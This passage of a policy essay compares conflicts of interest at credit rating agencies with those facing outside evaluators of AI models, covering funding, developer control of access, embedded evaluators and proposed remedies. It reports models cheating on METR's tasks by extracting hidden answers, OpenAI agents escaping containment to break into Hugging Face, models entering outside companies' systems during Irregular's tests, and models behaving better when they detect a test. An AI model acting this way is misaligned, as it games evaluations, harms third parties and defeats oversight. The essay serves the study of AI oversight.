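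Another part of the act showed how much the market still depended on ratings. It removed an exemption that had protected agencies from being sued as experts when an issuer included their ratings in its official sale documents. In July 2010 the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include them. SEC rules at the time required the documents for publicly sold asset-backed securities to disclose the ratings, so issuers could not comply and sales stopped. Within days the SEC's staff told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out without facing enforcement action. The staff later extended this relief indefinitely, and the agencies avoided the new liability.

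Any adviser would be wary of unlimited lawsuits from disappointed investors, so the agencies' refusal doesn't show that they thought their ratings were worthless. But the regulator backed down before they did, which showed their bargaining power. Two years after the crash, they could halt a market by refusing to accept legal liability for their ratings.

Dodd-Frank also requires agencies to keep better records, which at least makes some old problems visible. Griffin and Tang had found that agencies didn't document departures from their CDO models. An agency must now record why a rating on an asset-backed security differs materially from what its model implied. In its 2024 examinations, the SEC found that one of the three large agencies had failed to record this in one case. It also found that a senior employee who worked in sales at a small agency had discussed with an analyst the need to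 change numerous ratings, and that a committee met at short notice to act on them. The agency denied that this was an attempt to influence the ratings.

The SEC may have fewer examiners to notice such things in future. It lost 18% of its staff in the year to September 2025, and its credit-rating division had some of the largest losses, according to a government audit described in PYMNTS's *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump* (2026).

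### Stopping issuers from choosing

None of these reforms stops an issuer from choosing its rater. Mathis and colleagues proposed a "platform-pays" model that would. An issuer would pay a central platform, such as a stock exchange or a clearing house, which would choose and pay the agency. The agency would still earn a fee from each deal it rates, but it couldn't win more deals by being lenient, and the issuer couldn't threaten to go elsewhere.

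In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar scheme. It would have added section 15E(w) to the Securities Exchange Act and created a board, made up mostly of investors' representatives, to assign a rating agency to each new structured security. The board could have assigned agencies at random or given more work to those with better records. Issuers could still have bought extra ratings, but they couldn't have avoided the assigned one.

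The scheme would have dealt with shopping and catering better than the upfront fees in the Cuomo agreement, because neither agency nor issuer would gain from a friendly relationship. But random assignment gives an agency no reason to do good work, since careless agencies get as many deals as careful ones. Rewarding past accuracy fixes this in principle, but lax ratings can look accurate until a slump, so the board might have spent the next boom sending more work to the most lenient agency. An assigned rating would also carry an official endorsement, which could make investors even less inclined to check it.

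The final act replaced the scheme with a study, after which the SEC was to set up an assignment system if it thought one necessary or appropriate. It was to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one. The SEC sent its report to Congress in December 2012 (*Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*) and held the public discussion the report recommended in May 2013. It never adopted an assignment system, and section 15E(w) never became law.

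### Private ratings for insurers

The conflict has since reappeared in a form that barring issuers from choosing their raters wouldn't fully address. Insurers have bought large amounts of private credit, meaning loans that investors make directly to companies rather than through publicly traded bonds. Many of these loans have private ratings, which the agency shares only with its client and selected investors.

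An American insurer's capital requirement depends on the grades its securities receive from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators. The NAIC has its own analysts, but it normally converts an agency's rating directly into a grade. According to SFA's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), insurers use this exemption from NAIC analysis for about 80% of their fixed-income securities.

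Before adjustments for tax and diversification, a life insurer needs about $4.5 million of capital to hold $100 million of bonds rated BB, but only about $1.5 million if they are rated BBB. The insurer therefore gains from a high rating, and it may be the one paying the agency. This differs from the usual complaint about issuer-pays, which is that the seller wants a high rating and the buyer wants an accurate one. Egan-Jones argues that there are fewer conflicts of interest when investors pay. That is reasonable if the investor wants advice on what to buy, but much less so if it wants to reduce its capital requirement. The SEC's staff make the same point about clients who use a rating to set their own capital, and they think the pressure to be lenient is stronger for private ratings.

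An NAIC study found signs of leniency in private ratings of insurers' investments, which covered about $350 billion at the end of 2023. The study compared these ratings with grades from the NAIC's own analysts. Ratings from smaller agencies were notably higher on average and more likely to differ from the analysts' grades, according to a *Financial Times* article in the *ESMA public response annex* that Scope Ratings, a European competitor, submitted to the EU's markets regulator. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, also warned that private ratings could be inflated.

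KBRA called the NAIC's research "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch, which had drawn attention to it, of trying to win business. Both large and small agencies have a commercial interest in this argument. The study measures disagreement between the agencies and the NAIC's analysts, and the analysts could be the ones who are wrong. Only losses on the loans would show who is right, and most of the loans are too recent to have been through a severe recession.

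In its defence, KBRA says that it uses the same staff and methods for private and public ratings. It also says that its private structured-finance ratings have been slightly more stable than its public ones, at 97.7% on its measure against 96%. But stability is weak evidence of accuracy. Mortgage ratings were also very stable until 2007, and outsiders have less chance to challenge a rating they can't see.

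After the crisis, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) stopped relying on ratings for mortgage securities and began analyzing their likely losses separately, as it still does. It kept the automatic exemption for most other investments, which are graded from agency ratings. More than 152,000 securities were graded this way in 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026). The NAIC is now drafting a procedure for checking whether each agency's ratings deserve this treatment, and aims to adopt it before the end of 2026. The procedure would let regulators look most closely at the ratings that save insurers the most capital.

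### Which explanation predicted this?

The evidence after 2008 counts against the theory that investors permanently abandon a rating agency after a scandal. In February 2015, S&P admitted that business concerns had influenced its decisions about its CDO model, which made it harder to believe that investors had simply forgiven an honest mistake. Hunt's argument suggests that such an admission should have made investors question S&P's other ratings, but its ratings revenue was $2.46 billion in 2014, $2.43 billion in 2015 and $2.54 billion in 2016. Some investors had probably drawn conclusions about S&P's conduct when the government sued in 2013, but revenue didn't fall then.

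If deHaan is right, investors relied less on corporate ratings after the crisis, yet companies kept paying for them. Partnoy's theory explains this best, if we count private requirements as well as official rules. CalPERS kept using the agencies it had sued, which is a small example of demand that doesn't depend on trust. Private ratings for insurers are a much larger one.

The theory doesn't explain why corporate ratings became stricter, or why ratings of structured products became more generous where new competitors were gaining business. The stricter corporate ratings suggest that the agencies were worried about their standing with investors, courts or regulators. Catering to issuers better explains the more generous structured ratings, and it also fits S&P's return to rating commercial mortgage securities.

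One agency, S&P, did lose most of its business in a market almost overnight because of damage to its reputation. Issuers left in 2011 after it withdrew ratings that didn't follow its published method.

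## Who pays for and relies on outside tests of AI models

Like bond issuers, AI developers ask outsiders to examine their products and usually choose who does it. These outsiders, called AI evaluators, test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, such as breaking into computer systems or hiding what it is doing. METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and Britain's AI Security Institute all do this work, but they get their money in very different ways.

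### Donations, investors and taxes

METR is an American nonprofit funded mainly by donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. Its backers include foundations, the AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from advising the European Union's AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, so it can afford to turn down developers' money.

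METR still needs AI developers' models, which the developers let it use for free, both for evaluations and for its general research and engineering. METR's founder, Barnes, acknowledged this in an older fundraising note, written when METR still accepted some donations from developers' employees. METR has since stopped accepting those donations, but a developer that disliked its conclusions could still withdraw the free access.

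METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, all done without payment. Twelve involved the developer, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can download. Outsiders can test such models without asking the developer, but they can test an unreleased OpenAI model only if OpenAI provides it.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, began with philanthropic money, including a $2,178,700 grant recommended by Open Philanthropy. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) cited fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations, which suggests that some users pay for them. It also started a separate team to build products that monitor AI agents. If Apollo sells those products to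 developers, a harsh evaluation could lose it product sales as well as future evaluation work.

Irregular, a private company in Tel Aviv, is the closest of the four to a rating agency paid by issuers. It describes the developers whose models it tests as its customers. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays a CNBC report, says Irregular has about 35 employees and has raised $80 million from the investment firms Sequoia and Redpoint, at a valuation of $450 million.

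The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so taxpayers fund it. It tests unreleased models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. It would not lose fees by being strict, but developers could stop giving it access to their models.

### What an evaluation delivers

An evaluation usually produces a report on particular capabilities or safeguards, not a single grade. OpenAI arranged separate outside assessments of GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

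Even one capability can be hard to reduce to a number. In June 2026 METR tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. But the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden information about the expected answer, and METR's estimate varied widely depending on how it counted these attempts (METR, 2026).

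| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores. The judgement may well be right, but it depended partly on OpenAI, which supplied those scores.

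OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report. METR says it understood that they were checking for confidential information, and that their review didn't change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

METR also reviews what developers write about their own risks. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work, and published its opinion. METR has also tested the systems that developers use to monitor AI agents inside their companies. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems, and another spent three weeks testing OpenAI's with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both tests revealed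 new weaknesses.

A broader pilot assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating outside the companies' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR made a similar statement after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) says that three outside researchers worked at OpenAI over a total of six days to investigate. Statements about redactions help readers, who can't otherwise tell a thorough report from one with the worst parts missing.

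### Who uses the results

Developers are the first to use an evaluation, because they get the results in time to change a model or delay its release. OpenAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. It also said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. That wording lets OpenAI decide what is relevant, although METR and Apollo also publish some results themselves.

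Governments use evaluators for advice as well as test results. The EU's AI Office pays METR for help with methods of assessing loss-of-control risks. In September 2026, METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident.

There is much less evidence that customers or insurers rely on these reports. A bank choosing a model for its call centre wants to know how often the model will give wrong answers, and an insurer wants to know how often those answers will lead to claims. Neither can learn this from a report on whether the model could automate AI research.

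### When Irregular's tests went wrong

In 2026 Irregular mistakenly left internet access open in a security test, and models from several developers got into the systems of outside companies. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its customers' disclosures all concerned the same underlying issue, which it has since fixed, and that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. It also says that it typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. Such short deadlines may have made mistakes harder to catch.

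Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, and OpenAI and Meta followed within a week. Google's became public only in mid-September, when Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May.

The developers described the cause differently. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic called it a misunderstanding with Irregular, which spreads the blame more evenly, and OpenAI mentioned both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding. Although Meta blamed the contractor, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter in August that questioned Meta's own containment and monitoring.

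Anthropic, a customer of Irregular, reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and then notified Irregular, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*. Meta learned about its own case from Irregular.

Irregular was slow to tell the public how many customers were involved. When a reporter asked on 7 August whether any other customers had been affected, it declined to say (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). In September it said it had told the relevant developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*), so it probably knew about Google's case when the reporter asked.

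Irregular says it delayed its account until the relevant customers had commented publicly. Contractors often protect their clients' confidences this way, but the delay meant the public had to wait for each developer to speak first. Even then, a critic quoted by The Record complained that outside readers couldn't check anything in the account.

No customer is known to have left Irregular. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with it. Meta and Google don't seem to have said publicly whether they will, and a developer could give Irregular less work without anyone outside noticing.

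This is weak evidence about whether evaluators with bad reputations lose customers. Irregular had failed to contain a test, but nobody had shown that its reports on the models were wrong. Some of its customers accepted that they had misunderstood the setup, which gave them less reason to leave. Its customers also had few alternatives. An AI executive quoted by Antena 3 named METR and Apollo as having similar expertise, but METR doesn't sell evaluations.

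### Laws that could require audits

Most outside testing is voluntary, but several laws and proposals could give evaluators more work. Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. In California, SB 813 as first introduced would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. That protection would make a certificate worth having even if nobody trusted the body that issued it. Another California bill, AB 1405, would make AI auditors register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct.

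Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models. The code allows exceptions, for example when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Signing is voluntary, but following the code helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can examine and publish.

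### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator would work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this arrangement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

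Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

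METR's arrangement with Anthropic is much stronger. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR may also object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material, which is a clear improvement on the terms OpenAI set in June.

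Not every outside evaluator of Anthropic gets these terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's claims about biological and chemical weapons, has narrower access and needs approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. But evaluators may need some of the same secrets to judge how dangerous a model is.

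OpenAI signed its first agreements in November, with Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than Altman promised. METR's first alignment assessment, for example, covers a single training run, the largest OpenAI has done of its kind, though METR can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like technical help than public oversight.

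Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to drop a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. So if an employee alerts Apollo to a serious problem, Apollo might be able to tell the public only that it couldn't confirm something.

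## Where the comparison with AI evaluators fits and where it breaks

Several writers on AI policy have compared AI evaluators to the rating agencies, and most conclude that developers shouldn't choose who tests their models.

### The comparison in print

Scholl makes the fullest comparison in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), a response to a proposal for independent verification organizations (IVOs). These private bodies would hold government licences and compete to check AI models against government standards. Hadfield and Clark set out a similar idea in *Regulatory Markets*. Scholl replies that the rating agencies had government recognition too. An agency that refused a AAA rating lost the deal to a more compliant rival, while the penalties for inflated ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. He expects IVOs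 to do the least the rules allow and to compete on speed and price.

Scholl also thinks the customers may be less demanding. People who buy a building usually want a strict fire code, because they would suffer in a fire. Some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient verifier, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on others.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) relies on Scholl's history when it says that issuer-pays "has failed before". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, makes the same comparison in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026). Both sources describe the agencies' failure mainly as rating shopping, but the evidence on CDOs points more towards catering. If evaluators cater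 to developers, making developers publish every evaluation they commission won't be enough, because there may be no harsh report to publish.

Others draw on financial auditing. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote audits of AI companies. Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on selling that company other services. They accept that some exceptions may be necessary because there are few experts and many of them own shares in AI companies. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, had already warned of auditors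 "compromised by selection, payment, or employment by auditees". The safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing* cover employment and some payments, but a developer could satisfy them all and still select the auditor it expected to be most lenient.

The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes IVOs, predicts the opposite. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* claims that competition among verifiers will produce "a race to the top on evaluations". A defender of a related plan by the policy writer Dean Ball admits on Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, that competition is an imperfect check. Whether competition raises standards depends on what wins an evaluator more work. If developers hire the evaluators, structured finance after 2008 is a discouraging precedent, because new agencies gave higher ratings than the old ones and the old ones followed.

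The Progressive Policy Institute defends issuer-pays itself, arguing that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. The ratings therefore contained real information, but the agencies could rank bonds correctly and still give too many of them a AAA. An AI evaluator could likewise rank three models correctly from safest to most dangerous and still be wrong to pass any of them.

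### Fees, clients and the freedom to go elsewhere

In most models of lax ratings, the agency earns its fee only if the rating is favorable. This condition holds only weakly for AI evaluators. METR takes no money from developers, and taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute. Developers do pay Irregular and Accenture, but nobody has shown that the fees depend on what they find. A paid evaluator can still hope for more work, and Accenture's relationship with Anthropic extends well beyond one evaluation. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. There is good evidence about who funds the main evaluators, but very little about their contracts.

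AI evaluators probably depend more on a few large clients than rating agencies did in mortgages, where the five biggest issuers sold 39% of the deals in 2006. METR's pilot study of risks inside AI companies covered four developers. An evaluator whose only income was equal fees from those four would get 25% from each, well above the 10% limit that American rules set for rating agencies. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* makes a similar point about small assessors that rely on the companies they assess. Brundage and his co-authors suggest that an audit firm could stay under a limit of this kind more easily if it also had customers outside frontier AI. That would help, but it would also favour large consulting firms over specialists.

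Developers can also drop an evaluator more easily than banks could drop a rating agency. A bank needed somebody's rating to sell a AAA bond, whereas a developer can usually release a model with no outside evaluation. Public pressure has made that harder since the incidents of 2026, and good evaluators are scarce, which gives the best-known ones some bargaining power. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. There is no public case of a developer dropping a strict evaluator for a lenient one, so the evidence shows only that developers have the opportunity to do so. But a search for proof of rating shopping in 2005 would also have found little, because investors never saw the opinions that issuers had rejected.

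### Access instead of fees

An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose access to a developer's systems by being strict. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who works on AI auditing, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they "have to be careful" if they want developers to invite them again. Her account is second-hand and the evaluators are anonymous, but it is the most direct evidence available that developers' control over access affects what evaluators are willing to say.

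Developers may have more influence over evaluators through access than through money. A rating agency that a company refused to hire could still publish an unsolicited rating based on the company's accounts, but an evaluator can't test an unreleased model without access to it. The risk of losing access can also sway people who don't care about money. Someone who wants only to make AI safer might soften a paragraph this year to see a more dangerous model next year, and might even be right to. The evaluator then needs the double reputation that Frenkel described for rating agencies, with the public seeing it as strict and developers seeing it as easy to work with.

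How much this matters depends on the kind of work. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research writes that the organisation doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, so losing them would be unfortunate but not fatal. State funding alone is no protection. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements.

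Developers have other ways to limit what an evaluator learns. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessment team and chooses which employees the team may interview. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But any employees who believe Balesni and Korbak will be more careful about what they tell evaluators, even if OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissals.

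### Evaluators who become employees

Analysts left the rating agencies for banks that paid far more, and AI companies can offer evaluators a similar raise. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the median American professor of philosophy, politics or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. He thinks the chance to see advanced models may be even more tempting than the salary.

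Hashim's examples are mostly academics, so they don't show how often evaluators leave for the companies they test. People also move from AI companies to evaluators. Brundage came from OpenAI, and METR's founder had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. These moves give evaluators knowledge they can't easily get elsewhere, but they also mean that many evaluators assess former colleagues and possible future employers. No study has tested whether this affects their findings. For mortgage ratings, too, the evidence in the record is mostly anecdotal.

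### Products that are hard to judge

AI models are even harder to assess than mortgage bonds, which were complicated and depended on borrowers' statements about their incomes that analysts couldn't check. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about behaviour outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that testing several interacting models instead of one adds many more sources of variation. A model may also behave better during a test if it can distinguish the test from real use, a problem analysts didn't face with pools of loans.

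The volume of material is another problem. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack acknowledged they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. If several evaluators use the same AI systems to read the same kind of records, they may all overlook the same thing, much as the rating agencies were all optimistic about house prices.

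This condition has the strongest evidence, because the evidence comes from the evaluators themselves. It also makes leniency hard to detect. METR published all of its widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have published only the one its client preferred and defended it as a reasonable choice.

### Which failures of 2026 were evaluators' mistakes?

In the rating models, an agency is most tempted to inflate its ratings when exposure is unlikely and its bad ratings will all fail together. Most of the embarrassing incidents that AI systems caused in 2026 reveal little about whether evaluators' findings are accurate, so they offer little reassurance by that standard, even though they came one after another and the companies involved had to explain themselves.

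| Event | Who ran the test | What went wrong | Was it an outside evaluator's mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | AI agents escaped an isolated environment | No. Outsiders investigated afterwards |
| Break-ins during Irregular's tests | Irregular | The test environment had internet access | At least partly, in running the test. Nobody has shown that a finding was wrong |
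| Unusable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | The model cheated | No. METR reported the problem |
| METR's two security incidents | Not a test | Attackers targeted METR | Possibly, in protecting information. METR believes they got nothing sensitive |

The equivalent of a AAA bond defaulting would be a model doing something dangerous after an evaluator reported that it couldn't or wouldn't. None of these cases qualifies, and no other is publicly known.

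The incidents suggest that failures to contain a model during a test are less rare than the comparison assumes. An evaluator that fails this way now has a fair chance of being exposed, which should make evaluators more careful about containment. These failures can still be correlated, because several developers used the same contractor and a single fault there affected them all. But a mistaken judgement that a model is safe may still go undiscovered for years.

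Bond defaults are also easier to count than AI evaluators' mistakes. Once a AAA bond missed a payment, anyone could compare the outcome with the rating. Suppose two evaluators each test 50 models, five of which have a dangerous flaw. The careful evaluator overlooks one of the five and the careless one overlooks four. If each overlooked flaw has a 10% chance of causing harm that someone traces back to the test, the careful evaluator has a 90% chance of keeping a clean record and the careless one has a 66% chance. Their records would barely distinguish them, even though 50 evaluations would be a long history in this field.

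More specific claims would help because they are much easier to refute than a general statement that a model is acceptably safe. Mowshowitz lists four that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI, including that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use. If Apollo endorses that claim and someone later finds such an attempt in the records, everyone will be able to see that Apollo was wrong.

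### Trust and demand from rules

We know less about whether people trust evaluations too much. Buyers of AAA mortgage bonds relied heavily on the rating, whether from naivety or because rules rewarded it. Few customers or insurers seem to rely on reports about dangerous AI capabilities, so few can be misled by them yet. But Kalkar and colleagues cite a Fathom survey in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of independent verification organizations (IVOs), though hardly any existed. Fathom is an interested party, but the result suggests that a certificate could win public trust before any evaluator had a record to justify it. Hunt described something similar in credit agencies' ratings of new products.

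A single grade would make this worse. Investors read AAA the same way whether it was given to a company or a CDO, and that caused much of the trouble. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to one version of a system and one use, so that a result for a classroom tutor couldn't reassure someone who uses the same model to screen job applicants.

Rules created much of the demand for bond ratings but so far create little demand for AI evaluations. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, sets standards for IVOs without requiring any developer to hire one. That may change quickly, since the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would make large developers undergo an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months. Connecticut is running a pilot in which certification will help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let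 AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A developer would want the certificate for its legal value, as insurers want a BBB rating because it lets them hold less capital. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to meet a legal requirement. This condition is therefore mostly a forecast for AI evaluators, though bond ratings are a good precedent for it.

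### No price and no contract

Investors who distrusted a bond's rating could demand a higher yield. No comparable price shows whether people distrust an AI evaluation. If the developer is publicly traded, its share price reflects its sales and prospects far more than the quality of one safety report.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes creating a market price for AI risk by having developers issue catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Developers would pay more interest if they scored badly on a "Catastrophic Risk Index". The proposal cites credit ratings as a favourable example. But whoever calculated the index would face the problem that mortgage-bond issuers created for the rating agencies, because developers would save money by getting better scores. Market prices also did little to expose bad AAA ratings before the crash,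 so the lack of such prices for AI matters less than one might think.

The people at risk are also different. A pension fund that held an overrated bond had chosen to buy it, could have paid less and could later sue, as CalPERS did. Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to the attack on it. The victims of a dangerous model may never have bought anything from its developer, let alone read an evaluation. The difference is one of degree, since the mortgage crash also hurt millions of people who had never owned a mortgage bond. But it limits how much informing customers can help, because a customer who fully understands a model's risks may still buy it if others bear them.

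### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

The best-developed remedy is to stop developers from choosing their evaluators and paying them directly. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. A separate body would decide which evaluators qualify. Developers could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict or lack of skill, but couldn't pick the replacement. A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse with a similar role, and Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding.

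Having an administrator assign AI evaluators would resemble the board that Congress considered for structured finance and the SEC never created. Scholl objects that assigning evaluators at random would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. Kalkar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having evaluators bid for work. The administrator would check the technical quality of each bid before comparing prices, and would use reviews of evaluators' past work to decide who gets the next job. Reviewers would examine the work itself, so they could identify careless evaluators without waiting for a disaster. But reviewers need a reliable standard for good work, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that validated methods and institutions to certify evaluators mostly don't exist yet.

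The law also needs to require companies to pay into the fund. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions on users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the money. Mandatory company fees already support the review of new medicines and the American body that oversees auditors. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer and charge the firm for it. An AI regulator could do the same without creating a new market, provided it had the power to order a review and enough expertise to know when one was needed.

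Assigning evaluators to developers would not by itself improve access, and an evaluator that the developer hadn't chosen might get even less cooperation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar work, under terms agreed in advance. Kalkar and colleagues would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer couldn't secure a pass by withholding information. That rule seems valuable and easy to adopt, as long as the people reading the report treat a lack of evidence as bad news. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, in the Financial Express, suggests that an independent security expert decide what to withhold when publication is disputed. These remedies matter more in AI than they would have in mortgages, because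 they also protect evaluators who take no fee.

More than 200 researchers and evaluators have asked AI developers to give several outside groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff. A second evaluation is useful only if it is independent of the first. Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same CDOs converged, perhaps because the arranging bank talked to both agencies. To remain independent, AI evaluators would have to reach their conclusions before learning each other's, and the developer would have to avoid passing information between them.

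Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid evaluators to sell advice to the companies they evaluate. The Indian evidence supports this, since rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies that bought other services from them. AI evaluation would lose more from this ban than credit rating would, because the people best able to find a weakness are often the best able to suggest how to fix it. A waiting period before evaluators could join a developer would cause a similar loss in a field with so few experts.

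### Insurance

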